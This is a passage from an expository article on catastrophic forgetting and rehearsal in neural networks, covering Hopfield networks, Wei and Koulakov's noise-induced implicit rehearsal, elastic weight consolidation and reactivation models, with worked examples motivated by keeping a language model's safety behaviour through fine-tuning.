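# Implicit and explicit rehearsal in neural networks: keeping older learned behaviour without the original training data

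## What networks forget, and what it means to rehearse

A neural network that keeps learning tends to lose some of what it learned earlier. Rehearsal is any process that renews the older learning so that it survives. The obvious way to rehearse is to recall the old memory or train again on examples of it. In 2014, Wei and Koulakov of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory proposed a less obvious way in *Long-Term Memory Stabilized by Noise-Induced Rehearsal*. In their mathematical model of brain tissue, a network maintains a memory without ever recalling it. Whether anything similar can happen in the networks behind current AI systems is a separate and harder question.

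Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests and to report honestly on its own work, and another company then trains the model further on the company's legal documents. The documents have nothing to do with refusing, but training on them changes the same numbers inside the model that produce the refusals, so the refusals may weaken. The natural remedy is to mix some of the original safety examples into the new training, but the company may not have them. The developer may keep them private, or some may contain material that nobody wants to circulate. Even if the company has the examples, repeating the safety training may cost too much. Other ways to preserve the old behaviour would therefore be useful.

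### How a network stores a memory

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons by analogy with the brain, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activity raises or lowers another's. Learning changes the weights. Many memories share them, so a change that helps one memory can damage others.

This is easiest to see in an attractor network: a recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back on each other) whose activity settles into one of several stored patterns. The standard version is the one that Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described. In its simplest form each neuron has the value +1 or −1, and a memory is a list of such values, one per neuron. The weight between neurons i and j is a sum over all the stored patterns:

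wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₐ cₐ pᵢᵃ pⱼᵃ

Here N is the number of neurons and pᵢᵃ is the value of neuron i in pattern a. The coefficient cₐ, the pattern strength, measures how strongly pattern a is present in the weights. In the standard Hopfield network, every pattern has a constant strength of 1. Wei and Koulakov let the strengths change over time, and their argument is about how the strengths change.

Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, produces this sum by strengthening the connections between neurons that are active together. When neurons take values of +1 or −1, each weight changes by the product of the two connected neurons' values, so it rises when they agree and falls when they disagree. To recall a memory, one sets the neurons to some starting values and then updates them one at a time. Each neuron's new value is the sign of the weighted sum of the other neurons' values.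 Hopfield showed that when the weights are symmetric, every change of state lowers an energy-like quantity, so the network must settle into a resting state, or attractor.

Four neurons are enough to show how this works. Let pattern A be (+1, +1, −1, −1) and pattern B be (+1, −1, +1, −1). The table gives the six weights in three situations, without the factor 1/N, which does not affect any signs.

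| Pair of neurons | A alone | A and B, both at strength 1 | A at strength 0.25, B at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −2 | −1.25 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −2 | −1.25 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | +1 | 0 | −0.75 |

If the network stores only A, corrupting A's first neuron gives (−1, +1, −1, −1). Neuron 1 then receives (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +3, so it flips back to +1. The other three neurons keep their values regardless of update order, so the network recovers A.

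Adding B cancels four of the six weights. A is still a resting state, but the repair has become a matter of luck. From the same damaged copy, the network returns to A if neuron 1 updates first. If neuron 4 updates first, it ends in (−1, +1, −1, +1), which is B with every sign reversed. (Storing a pattern this way always stores its mirror image too.)

Larger networks can store more patterns, but their capacity is still limited. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, the network could almost always recall five random patterns exactly. With fifteen, about half the patterns led to a resting state with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. Hopfield put the practical limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. Continuing to add patterns beyond capacity makes all of them irretrievable, including the new ones, unless the network has some way to forget. Hopfield tried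 capping the size of each weight, which left only the recent memories stable. A network of fixed size must therefore forget some things to keep learning, and the practical aim is to control which memories it loses.

### Decay and interference

A network can lose a memory through decay, in which weights fade or fluctuate without any new learning, or through interference, in which new learning overwrites the weights the memory uses.

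The last column of the table shows how a pattern can be lost through decay, without the network learning a new one. If the network spends all its time in pattern B, Hebbian learning keeps renewing B while A fades. With B at strength 1 and A at strength c, the input that holds each neuron at its value in A is 3c − 1, so A remains a resting state until c drops to one third. At a strength of 0.25, the network leaves A as soon as any neuron updates and settles into B or B's mirror image.

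Wei and Koulakov set out to explain how memories can outlast the synaptic changes that store them. The strengthening of a synapse, the brain's counterpart of a weight, lasts several hours in slices of hippocampus and four to five weeks in most experiments on living animals, while people keep some memories for decades. In their model, synapses have a limited lifetime. When they simulated 1,024 neurons without noise, the pattern that the network kept visiting held its strength, and the one it never visited decayed to zero. They argue that the mismatch in lifetimes would need explaining even if no new memories were formed.

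An artificial network's weights, by contrast, are stored in a file and don't fade, so a model that nobody trains will behave next year as it does today. Further training can make it forget, mostly through interference. Researchers call the severe cases catastrophic forgetting, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes as the abrupt loss of an earlier task while a network learns the current one. It happens because the weights that matter for the earlier task change to serve the new one.

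A remedy for decay may not prevent interference, or the reverse. A process that slowly strengthens every stored pattern could offset gradual decay and still be far too weak to resist a training run that changes the same weights in an afternoon. Blocking harmful updates from new training does nothing for a synapse that weakens on its own. This difference matters for applying Wei and Koulakov's idea to AI systems, because it addresses decay, while the company with the legal documents has a problem of interference.

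Interference can also be much more sudden than the smooth change in the weights suggests. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) followed individual memories in an 81-neuron network as it learned. They trained it on six random patterns, presenting each for 12 units of time and cycling through the set until time 6000. To see which memories existed at a given moment, they froze the weights and located the network's resting states. After this first training, the network had separate memories of four patterns and a single blended memory of the other two.

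They then switched to a new training set and tracked one of the old memories. It was still there at time 6060 but gone by 6066, a shorter time than the 72 units a single pass through the first training set had taken.

The cause was a bifurcation, a sudden change in the number or stability of a system's resting states while its parameters change smoothly. Each memory is like a valley, with a pass at the lowest point on its rim. New learning gradually reshapes the ground, moving the valley floor and the pass towards each other. When they meet, both vanish, and the network's activity can no longer settle there. The weights change only gradually throughout, so how far they have moved is probably a poor guide to how close a memory is to collapse.

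The same kind of event destroyed resting states during the first training, while the network was still cycling through the same six patterns. It had a separate memory of the fifth pattern at time 500 but had lost it by time 2000. In this network, at least, constantly repeating the original data did not guarantee that a memory would last.

The experiment does not separate the effect of interference from that of decay, because the learning rule Essex and colleagues used also makes weights decay, with a time constant of 300. Decay alone would shrink the old weights by about a fifth over the 65 time units before the collapse. The network is also small and learns by a Hebbian rule, whereas most modern networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce an error measure called the loss. Essex and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar bifurcations in other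 recurrent networks, but they have not tested this.

### Explicit and implicit rehearsal

In machine learning, rehearsal has a fairly settled meaning. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for methods that mix data from earlier training into the current session, which requires storing that data. Pseudorehearsal avoids the storage by retraining on random inputs paired with the old network's outputs for them.

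The distinction between explicit and implicit rehearsal comes from Wei and Koulakov. They call a memory explicit if the network's activity has been in that pattern within the lifetime of a synapse, and implicit if it has not. In explicit rehearsal, the network revisits a memory, so the whole pattern is present in its activity and Hebbian learning writes it into the weights again. They put an earlier brain model by Wittenberg and colleagues in this class. In that model, the network has to revisit every old memory before it fades, presumably during sleep, and Wei and Koulakov doubt that this is realistic when there are many memories. The term can also describe retraining on stored examples or on examples the network generated.

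Implicit rehearsal renews a memory through correlations in the network's ongoing activity, without the network recalling that memory. In Wei and Koulakov's model, random noise produces the activity, and the stored patterns shape its correlations as the activity passes through the connections.

Wei and Koulakov point out that they use "explicit" and "implicit" differently from psychologists, for whom explicit memory roughly covers facts a person can state and implicit memory covers skills such as riding a bicycle. Wei and Koulakov's terms describe how a network maintains a memory, whatever its content, and a memory can move between the two categories. A pattern that the network visits this week is explicit, but it becomes implicit if the network then goes without visiting it for longer than a synapse lasts. A language model's habit of refusing dangerous requests resembles a skill, so a psychologist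 might call it implicit memory. But if the developer maintains the habit by training on examples of refusals, the rehearsal is explicit in Wei and Koulakov's sense.

A doubtful case counts as explicit rehearsal if the old pattern, or any example of the old behaviour, passed through the network during the renewal, even if the network made the example up. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object to replaying stored data, a form of explicit rehearsal, because the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks. Implicit rehearsal would avoid this growth, since the same noise could renew many patterns at once.

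### Restraining the weights instead

Another family of methods rehearses nothing. These methods, which machine-learning researchers call regularisation, let the new training proceed but penalise changes to the weights that the old behaviour depends on. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. A network under EWC minimises

total loss = new-task loss + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᵒˡᵈ)²

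The new-task loss measures how badly the network does on the new task. In the added term, θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θᵢᵒˡᵈ is its value at the end of the old training. The squared difference acts like a spring pulling the weight back to its old value, and Fᵢ is the spring's stiffness. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. With λ at 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its stiffness is 10 but only 0.0125 if its stiffness is 0.1, so training on the new task can change the second weight almost freely.

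The stiffness comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to a small change in a weight. In the Bayesian justification for this, a probability distribution over the weights should contain all the information about them from the old data, and that distribution then serves as the starting point for learning the new task. The true distribution is intractable, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's old value and narrow where the Fisher information is high. This approximation treats the weights as independent of one another.

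The springs need to differ in stiffness. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the image pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Equal springs on all the weights protected the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second. Only EWC let the network remember the first task and learn the second. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of ten. Without EWC the total stayed below one, because the agents never learned to play more than one game. With EWC they learned several. Those agents also replayed recent experience from a separate short-term buffer for each game, so the Atari result combines EWC with some explicit rehearsal.

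In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on shuffled and rotated digits. They again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned the new tasks slightly less well. Digits are an easy test, however, and when Kemker and colleagues compared five kinds of remedy, including EWC, on images and sounds with 100 to 200 categories, performance was well below what the digit tests had suggested. They concluded that catastrophic forgetting remained unsolved.

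EWC also needs old examples, or inputs much like them, to calculate the Fisher information, and the company with the legal documents may not have them. The penalty uses no old examples once the new training has begun, so somebody can do the calculation while the safety data are still available and pass the results on with the model. A company that receives only the finished weights knows which values the penalty should pull them towards, but has to use other data to estimate how strongly it should pull on each weight.

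## How noise can renew a memory that is never recalled

Elastic weight consolidation depends on records made in advance, but the network in Wei and Koulakov's model has only its current weights, which are fading, and random noise. The noise carries no information about any memory, so everything needed to renew the memories has to come from the weights.

Each neuron receives its own random input. The connections amplify any part of this random activity that resembles a stored pattern, so pairs of neurons fluctuate together in ways that reflect the pattern. A learning rule that responds to these joint fluctuations then strengthens the connections that caused them. If the strengthening makes up for the decay, the memory lasts. Throughout this process, the network stays in the pattern it is currently recalling, and the noise moves it only slightly away and back.

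The loop can also fail, either because the strengthening is too weak to offset the decay or because it reinforces itself and grows uncontrollably. Which happens depends on the size of the noise, the shape of the learning rule and the strength the memory already has.

### How noise takes the shape of a memory

The neurons in the model have continuous firing rates, not just the two values +1 and −1. Neuron i receives an input current uᵢ and fires at a rate fᵢ = F(uᵢ), where F is a smooth rising curve. The currents follow

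τ duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ fⱼ + ξᵢ(t)

The constant τ sets how quickly the currents respond, and is 5 milliseconds in the simulations. The term ξᵢ(t) is white noise with amplitude σ, independent across neurons and over time. The weights wᵢⱼ are still the sum of the products pᵢᵃpⱼᵃ over the stored patterns, each multiplied by the pattern's strength cₐ and divided by N. The analysis assumes that the patterns are orthogonal, which for values of +1 and −1 means that any two agree on exactly half the neurons. Patterns A and B in the earlier four-neuron example meet this condition.

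While the network stays in the pattern it is recalling, noise pushes each neuron's current slightly above or below a steady value. For such small deviations, only the slope of F at that value matters. Wei and Koulakov call this slope g. If a neuron's current deviates by δu, its firing rate deviates by gδu, and the connections pass this change on to the other neurons.

Because the patterns are orthogonal, any deviation of the whole network splits into separate parts, one along each pattern, and each part feeds back only on itself:

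τ dδuₐ/dt = −(1 − gcₐ) δuₐ + ξₐ(t)

Here δuₐ is the part of the deviation that lies along pattern a, and ξₐ is the part of the noise along the same pattern. If the network has not stored the pattern, cₐ is zero and the deviation decays in about 5 milliseconds. If gcₐ is 0.9, feedback replaces nine tenths of what leaks away, and the deviation lasts ten times as long.

For example, suppose the four-neuron network is resting in A, has also stored B with gc at 0.9, and a burst of noise raises the current of neuron 1 alone by one unit. A quarter of a unit of this disturbance lies along B. Ten milliseconds later, that part has shrunk only to 0.20, while the parts along the two directions that belong to neither pattern have shrunk to 0.03. Leaving out the part along A, the deviations of the four neurons are now about +0.27, −0.20, +0.20 and −0.14. These have the same signs as B, (+1, −1, +1, −1),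 so the connections have turned noise in one neuron into a faint copy of B while the network stayed in A.

The next burst is just as likely to push the other way and produce a faint copy of B's mirror image. Over time the deviations average to zero, so the average firing rates show only A. B leaves its trace in the correlations: neurons 1 and 3 tend to rise and fall together, and neurons 1 and 2 tend to move in opposite directions. For the part of the fluctuations along pattern a, the average product of neuron i's deviation at time t₁ and neuron j's at time t₂ is

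⟨δuᵢ(t₁) δuⱼ(t₂)⟩ = (σ²/2τN) × 1/(1 − gcₐ) × exp(−|t₁ − t₂|(1 − gcₐ)/τ) × pᵢᵃ pⱼᵃ

The last factor, pᵢᵃpⱼᵃ, is what Hebbian learning would add to the weights if the network were recalling pattern a. The factor 1/(1 − gcₐ) sets the size of the correlation, and the exponential makes it fade over a time of τ/(1 − gcₐ). Both the size and the fading time grow as gcₐ approaches 1. When gcₐ is 0.9, the correlations are ten times as large as for a pattern the network never stored, and they fade over 50 milliseconds instead of 5.

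The total correlation is the sum of such terms over all the patterns, so the same noise can renew many memories at once. The formula holds only while the strength cₐ is below 1/g. At 1/g, the feedback replaces everything that leaks away, and the fluctuations no longer die out.

### How the learning rule turns correlation into weight

The model's learning rule is a form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse changes according to the relative timing of activity in the two neurons it joins. If the sending neuron is active s milliseconds before the receiving neuron, the change is proportional to A₊ exp(−s/τ₊). If it is active s milliseconds after, the change is proportional to A₋ exp(−s/τ₋). The amplitudes A₊ and A₋ set the strength of each effect, and a negative amplitude weakens the synapse. The windows τ₊ and τ₋ set how long a gap the rule still responds to.

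The weights meanwhile decay with a time constant τ₀, the synaptic lifetime. Putting the noise-driven correlations into the learning rule gives Wei and Koulakov's main result, their equation 18, for the strength c of a pattern that the network never visits:

τ₀ dc/dt = −c + 1/(1 − gc) × [ A′₊ / ((1 − gc)/τ + 1/τ₊) + A′₋ / ((1 − gc)/τ + 1/τ₋) ]

with A′₊ = αg²σ²A₊/(2τ), A′₋ = αg²σ²A₋/(2τ), and α the learning rate.

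The −c term is decay, and everything after it is renewal by noise. Each fraction in the brackets measures how much the correlation and one of the learning windows overlap in time. The correlation fades exponentially at the rate (1 − gc)/τ and the window at the rate 1/τ₊ or 1/τ₋, so integrating the product of the two exponentials over all time gaps gives one divided by the sum of their rates. The factor 1/(1 − gc) in front comes from the size of the correlation.

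Without noise (σ = 0), the renewal disappears and c decays as exp(−t/τ₀). With noise, the renewal depends on c, so two patterns in the same network, receiving the same noise, can evolve differently if their initial strengths differ.

The pattern the network is recalling follows a different equation because its steady activity also drives learning. This process, called explicit rehearsal, does not require noise.

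### Why the rule must weaken synapses as well

The simplest rule would strengthen a synapse whenever its two neurons are active close together in time, whichever comes first. Wei and Koulakov call this a symmetric non-negative rule, and they found that it cannot maintain an unvisited memory. With both amplitudes positive, the renewal can only grow as the pattern gets stronger, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1/g. A weak pattern decays to near zero, while a sufficiently strong one produces larger and longer correlations that strengthen it further. This feedback continues until the old pattern emerges in the network's activity by itself.

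For example, with the parameters of their simulations, given below, changing the sign of A₋ so that both halves of the rule strengthen makes renewal exceed decay at every strength below the ceiling. Even a pattern the network had never learned would then grow. Also halving the noise variance restores a stable point, but only at a strength of about 1.0, and patterns that start above about 6.7 still undergo runaway growth. Neither case gives the network a stable strength high enough to separate its old memories from patterns it never learned.

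Wei and Koulakov's solution is a rule that strengthens a synapse when its two neurons fire in one order and weakens it when they fire in the other, as experiments on real synapses often find. In their simulations, strengthening has an amplitude (A₊) of 2 and a window of 50 milliseconds, while weakening has an amplitude (A₋) of −1.2 and a window of 100 milliseconds. Strengthening is therefore the larger effect, but weakening occurs over longer gaps between spikes.

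For a very weak pattern, correlations last only about 5 milliseconds, and both windows capture nearly all of them, with overlaps of 4.5 milliseconds for strengthening and 4.8 for weakening. Multiplying these by the amplitudes gives +9.1 and −5.7, a net gain. For a pattern so strong that its correlations last 200 milliseconds, the overlaps are 40 and 66.7 milliseconds, and the two effects cancel at +80 and −80. If the pattern is any stronger than that, noise reduces its weight.

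As a pattern grows, its correlations outlast the short strengthening window and extend into the long weakening one, so a very strong pattern is weakened before it reaches the ceiling. This only works if the weakening window has a larger total area than the strengthening window. Here the areas are 1.2 × 100 = 120 for weakening and 2 × 50 = 100 for strengthening.

A rule with more weakening than strengthening would erase the pattern the network is recalling, because that pattern's activity is steady and so is correlated over time gaps of every length. Wei and Koulakov therefore add a second component to the learning rule, which varies over hours or more and makes the rule's total area positive. They suggest that it could come from metabolic and other constraints. Experiments on synaptic plasticity usually measure only the fast component, which renews the unvisited memories in the model. The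 slow component, which preserves the memory being recalled, is an extra assumption.

Wei and Koulakov call the rule that works "antisymmetric", which can also mislead. In a strictly antisymmetric rule, the strengthening and weakening halves would have equal size and equal windows. The two fractions in equation 18 would then cancel at every strength, because noise-driven correlations are the same forwards and backwards in time, with each neuron leading the other equally often. *Stable memory with unstable synapses* (Susman, Brenner and Barak, 2018) similarly shows that a perfectly antisymmetric rule changes only the part of the weights in which the connection from i to j is the opposite of the connection from j to i. Hopfield's patterns lie in the other part, where the two connections are equal.

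The mechanism therefore depends on the difference between a strong, brief strengthening effect and a weaker, longer weakening one. The order of activity is not essential, because a rule that ignored order could produce exactly the same equation if it strengthened connections for gaps under about 51 milliseconds and weakened them for longer gaps. The symmetric rule in the paper fails because it never weakens connections.

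### The strengths at which a memory can last

The simulations use α = 9,000, g = 0.1 and σ = 0.1118, with the amplitudes and time constants given above. The noise variance σ² is then 0.0125, so A′₊ is 9,000 × 0.01 × 0.0125 × 2 / 10 = 0.225, and A′₋ is −0.135. Writing x for 1 − gc, equation 18 simplifies to

τ₀ dc/dt = −c + 0.45(x − 0.025) / [x(x + 0.05)(x + 0.1)]

The table shows this for several strengths. The net change is the renewal minus c, and dividing it by the synaptic lifetime gives how fast the strength changes.

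| Strength c | Size of correlations, compared with an unstored pattern | Duration of correlations | Renewal by noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 ms | 0.38 | +0.38 |
| 0.41 | 1.04 | 5.2 ms | 0.41 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 ms | 1.30 | −3.70 |
| 8.69 | 7.6 | 38 ms | 8.69 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 50 ms | 11.25 | +2.25 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 100 ms | 15.00 | +5.50 |
| 9.67 | 31 | 153 ms | 9.67 | 0 |
| 9.75 | 40 | 200 ms | 0 | −9.75 |

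Renewal and decay balance at three pattern strengths. The balance at 0.41 is stable, since patterns slightly weaker or stronger than this drift back to it. But this strength is no use for storing a memory, because a pattern the network never learned also drifts up from zero to 0.41 and can't be told apart from a forgotten one.

The balance at 8.69 is unstable. A pattern just below it decays to 0.41, and a pattern just above it grows towards 9.67, where the balance is stable again. A memory can survive at this upper point without being recalled. Above it, the brake brings the strength back down, and the ceiling is at 10. Wei and Koulakov call the unstable point the transition point and describe a network with two stable strengths as bistable.

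They estimate from their simulations that the transition lies at about 9, and that a memory can last if it starts between 9 and 10. The equation gives 8.69, which is reasonably close. Chance fluctuations may explain part of the difference. A pattern that starts just above 8.69 grows slowly at first, so a small downward fluctuation can push it back below that value.

The usable range is narrow. A memory at 9.67 falls below the transition if it loses about a tenth of its strength, and the noise that maintained it can then no longer stop its decay.

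The noise also has to be strong enough. Halving its variance halves the renewal at every value of c. With the original noise, the renewal peaks at about 15.1, near c = 9.46. With half the variance, the peak is 7.5, which is less than the 9.46 that decay removes at that point. The upper stable point and the transition then disappear, and every unvisited memory fades to the one remaining stable point, at about 0.20. The upper point disappears once the variance falls below about 63 per cent of its original value.

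Too much noise would cause a different problem. If the variance were more than about 4.3 times the original, equation 18 would give renewal greater than decay at every strength from zero to the upper point. Patterns the network never learned would then grow to full strength along with the real memories. The equation assumes small fluctuations, so it may not be accurate for noise that large, but it suggests that the network can distinguish its memories from other patterns only when the noise is within a limited range.

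A higher learning rate can compensate for weaker noise, because equation 18 depends only on the product of α and σ². For the analysis to be self-consistent, the noise must be weak enough for the straight-line approximation to F to hold, yet strong enough to support the upper stable point. Wei and Koulakov show that a sufficiently high learning rate allows both conditions to be met, since it reduces the noise needed to maintain the memory without increasing fluctuations in the currents.

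### What happened in the simulations

Equation 18 replaces the moment-to-moment correlations with their averages and treats the patterns as exactly orthogonal. To check these simplifications, Wei and Koulakov simulated a network of 1,024 neurons that learned continuously from the actual noise. They used random patterns, which were only approximately orthogonal. They first let the network settle with a single pattern, the one it would keep visiting. Then they added one or more unvisited patterns at a chosen strength and recorded how all the strengths changed.

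The synaptic lifetime was 200 seconds, far shorter than the weeks that real synapses last. A longer lifetime would have made the simulations impractical, because the computer had to follow activity millisecond by millisecond.

The network without noise lost its unvisited pattern. With noise, the outcome depended on the starting strength. When the unvisited pattern started below the transition, it decayed to the level an arbitrary pattern has by chance. When it started above the transition, it fluctuated around the upper stable point and lasted much longer than 200 seconds. The visited pattern kept its strength in both runs. Together, these results are good evidence for the mechanism, because neither noise alone nor a high starting strength alone preserved the memory.

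The network was less reliable at maintaining several memories at once. With two unvisited patterns, one began to decay after about 400 seconds, or two synaptic lifetimes. With five, the network lost two during the run, although Wei and Koulakov had raised the noise amplitude to 0.125. According to equation 18, that increase should have helped, because it lowers the transition to about 8.35 and barely changes the upper point, which gives a memory's strength more room to fluctuate. Wei and Koulakov attribute the losses to chance. Each strength moves as a random walk with a drift towards its stable point, and a brief dip below the transition is enough to start the decay.

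Wei and Koulakov expect such dips to be much rarer in a brain. Each weight averages the noise over about one synaptic lifetime, so a longer lifetime smooths out more of it. They estimate that the square of the relative fluctuation in a pattern's strength is roughly the length of the learning window divided by the synaptic lifetime. With a window of 100 milliseconds and a lifetime of 200 seconds, the fluctuation is about 2 per cent, or 0.2 in absolute terms for a pattern near the upper stable point. With a lifetime of two weeks, it would be about 0.03 per cent. In their simulations, memories lasted longer when they increased the synaptic lifetime, which fits the direction of the estimate, but they did not test anything close to a biological lifetime.

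Five memories is also a small number for a network this size, which could hold about 150 by Hopfield's rough limit of 0.15 patterns per neuron. In the equation, orthogonal patterns don't affect one another, so the noise could renew any number of them. The simulations don't show how many it can renew when the patterns overlap by chance.

The simulations also calculate the fluctuations with the same straight-line approximation as the equation, so they cannot show how the full nonlinear network would behave. They measure pattern strength, and Wei and Koulakov do not report testing whether the network could still recall an unvisited pattern from a damaged copy at the end of a run.

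### What the model leaves out

A memory's strength has to reach the narrow upper range before noise can maintain it, and the model does not explain how it gets there. Wei and Koulakov attribute this to systems consolidation, the slow process by which the brain is thought to make new memories permanent. They propose that consolidation brings a pattern's strength close to the upper stable point and noise then keeps it there. Without such a process, whether a pattern lasted would depend on its strength when the network stopped visiting it. With the simulated parameters, it would last if that strength was between about 8.7 and 10, and fade if it was lower.

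In this model, a memory can survive without recall only if the noise stays fairly steady. If the noise stopped, a memory at 9.67 would fall below the transition in about 21 seconds, a tenth of a synaptic lifetime, and turning the noise back on would not restore it. If the variance halved, the fall would take about 70 seconds. For a synapse that lasts four weeks, the same proportions give about three days with no noise, or ten days at half the variance. The exact figures depend on parameters chosen for a simulation, and real brains are never that quiet.

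Overlap between memories could use up much of the safety margin. Two random patterns in a network of 1,024 neurons typically overlap by about 3 per cent, meaning that the share of neurons on which they agree and the share on which they disagree differ by about 3 percentage points. If both patterns have a strength of 9.67, the network amplifies noise in what they have in common as if the strength were 9.97, almost at the ceiling, and noise in their difference as if it were 9.37. The learning rule would tend to correct both values. But memories of related things may well overlap by much more than 3 per cent, and equation 18 has no term for that.

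A memory could also change without losing strength. Wei and Koulakov point out that each memory is spread over nearly all the synapses, so the pattern can survive while individual synapses vary. This helps explain how a lasting memory can rest on unstable synapses, but it also means that small changes could build up until the pattern has become a different one. They expect this to be slow because so many synapses are involved. Equation 18 would not show this change because it tracks only the strength of a fixed pattern.

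The largest omission in Wei and Koulakov's simulations, for a network that keeps learning, is interference. Their network keeps visiting the same pattern, and nothing new overwrites the old ones. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* describes a model that includes a constant stream of new memories and synaptic decay. But that network renews old memories by revisiting them, so it stops rehearsing any memory it can no longer retrieve.

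Equation 18 allows a rough calculation of how much overwriting could be repaired by noise. Suppose new learning lowers a pattern's strength from 9.67 to 9 and then stops. With the parameters used in the simulation, noise would bring the strength back to 9.6 in about 30 seconds. If new learning lowers it to 8.5 instead, the strength keeps falling to 0.41.

Whether a memory survives depends on how quickly new learning weakens it, as well as by how much. The upward pull is greatest near a strength of 9.45, where it could restore about 5.6 units of strength per synaptic lifetime. New learning that steadily removed more than that would eventually erase the memory, whatever its starting strength. The noise might therefore repair small or gradual damage, but a training run much shorter than a synaptic lifetime could push a memory below the transition before the noise had much effect.

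## Explicit rehearsal by reactivation, stored examples and generated examples

Explicit rehearsal can repair a memory faster than noise can repair it, but it has to reactivate each memory separately, before that memory becomes too weak to reactivate. In brain models, stored patterns reactivate by themselves, while in machine learning, developers have to supply old examples or substitutes for them.

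### Reactivation at rest

Fauth and van Rossum (2019), in *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover*, modelled a network whose synapses can weaken or disappear. Any two of its 240 neurons can form up to 16 synapses. New synapses appear at random in vacant places and start very weak. A weak synapse lasts about an hour on average and a full-strength one about a month, so a connection survives only if something keeps its synapses strong.

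In the simulations, three groups of 30 neurons first receive strong stimulation in turn, typically for nine hours. Hebbian learning turns each group into a cell assembly, a set of neurons connected to each other so strongly that activity in some can activate the rest. The network then alternates between sensory phases, in which random patterns drive the neurons outside the assemblies, and rest phases with no outside input. On average, sensory phases last four hours and rest phases last two.

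During rest, feedback among an assembly's neurons can drive them all to high activity, while inhibition across the network keeps the other assemblies quiet. The active assembly's synapses strengthen quickly, but they also undergo short-term depression, in which a heavily used synapse transmits less for several seconds. This weakens the feedback until the assembly switches off, and another assembly can then become active. The complete pattern is active each time, so this is explicit rehearsal.

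Without rest phases, the weights inside the assemblies decayed, and the synapses then disappeared over several days. With rest phases, the assemblies survived and even gained synapses. About 10 per cent of their synapses turned over each day, so the memory outlasted the synapses that first held it. Even three minutes of rest could maintain strong connections through sensory phases of up to 20 hours.

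Rest also improved pattern completion, the ability to recover a memory from a damaged copy. Fauth and van Rossum corrupted each pattern by switching off some of its neurons and switching on the same number of wrong ones. Right after learning, errors increased once the corruption exceeded 15 per cent. After the rest phases, the network tolerated much more corruption. They measured this by checking whether each neuron's input was on the correct side of its threshold. This test shows that the conditions for recall improved, but it does not follow recall to completion.

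An assembly can switch on only while the excitation between its neurons exceeds the inhibition, which requires the equivalent of 3.5 full-strength synapses per connection. By Fauth and van Rossum's formula, an assembly that starts with eight such synapses per connection drops below this threshold after about 27 hours without reactivation. Starting with twelve delays the drop only to about 32 hours, because synapses disappear faster as they weaken. In one run, Fauth and van Rossum stopped all creation and removal of synapses after learning. The assemblies lasted for days, but a long sensory phase about 100 hours in pushed them below the threshold, and the network lost them all.

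Reactivation can also change a memory while renewing it. When two assemblies shared five neurons, both survived if short-term depression, which temporarily weakens synapses, ended each activation. Fauth and van Rossum then replaced short-term depression with a mechanism that makes neurons less excitable after they have been active. Shared neurons that had just been active with one assembly were then less likely to join the other, and each shared neuron eventually belonged to only one assembly.

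The simulation followed only a few assemblies. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* extends rehearsal to a network that never stops learning. Each memory has a strength A, which plays the same part as the pattern strength c. It starts at 1, decays over a time τ, and rises by an amount b at each rehearsal:

dA/dt = −A/τ + b × (rehearsals per unit of time)

Rehearsals occur at random, more often for memories with a large basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the network settles into that memory. The basin vanishes if A falls below a critical value. That value rises as the network fills up, because every other memory adds interference:

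critical A = a √((f/N) Σₖ Aₖ²)

Here N is the number of neurons, f is the share of neurons active in each memory, and a is about 4.7 when f is 1 per cent.

In one simulation of 8,000 neurons, τ was the time the network took to learn 160 new memories. Each established memory received about five rehearsals in that time, which added 0.3 apiece, so strengths settled around 1.5. The critical strength was about 0.4. Without rehearsal, a memory takes about 1.3τ to fall from 1.5 to 0.4. A gap that long is unlikely at any given moment, but some memories eventually go through one, and the network loses them.

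With rehearsal, the chance of recalling a memory falls smoothly with its age, over a characteristic time of about 18τ. Without rehearsal, the same equations give a sharp cut-off at about 3τ, with nearly perfect recall of younger memories and no recall of older ones.

More rehearsal can preserve established memories at the expense of new ones. With ten rehearsals per τ, each adding 0.25, established memories lasted about twice as long, but the extra interference raised the critical value closer to the strength of a new memory. Some new memories then disappeared before they could become established. The model also assumes that the rehearsal rate is proportional to the size of the basin, rather than simulating how activity moves from one memory to another. This assumption remains untested.

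### Replaying stored examples

*Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* also points out that brain models and machine learning research attribute forgetting to different causes. The network in the paper's model forgets because it has more to store than it can hold. Deep learning research usually assumes that a network has enough room and would learn everything if all the data arrived together, but forgets because the data arrives in sequence. Mixing old examples into the new data directly addresses this second cause.

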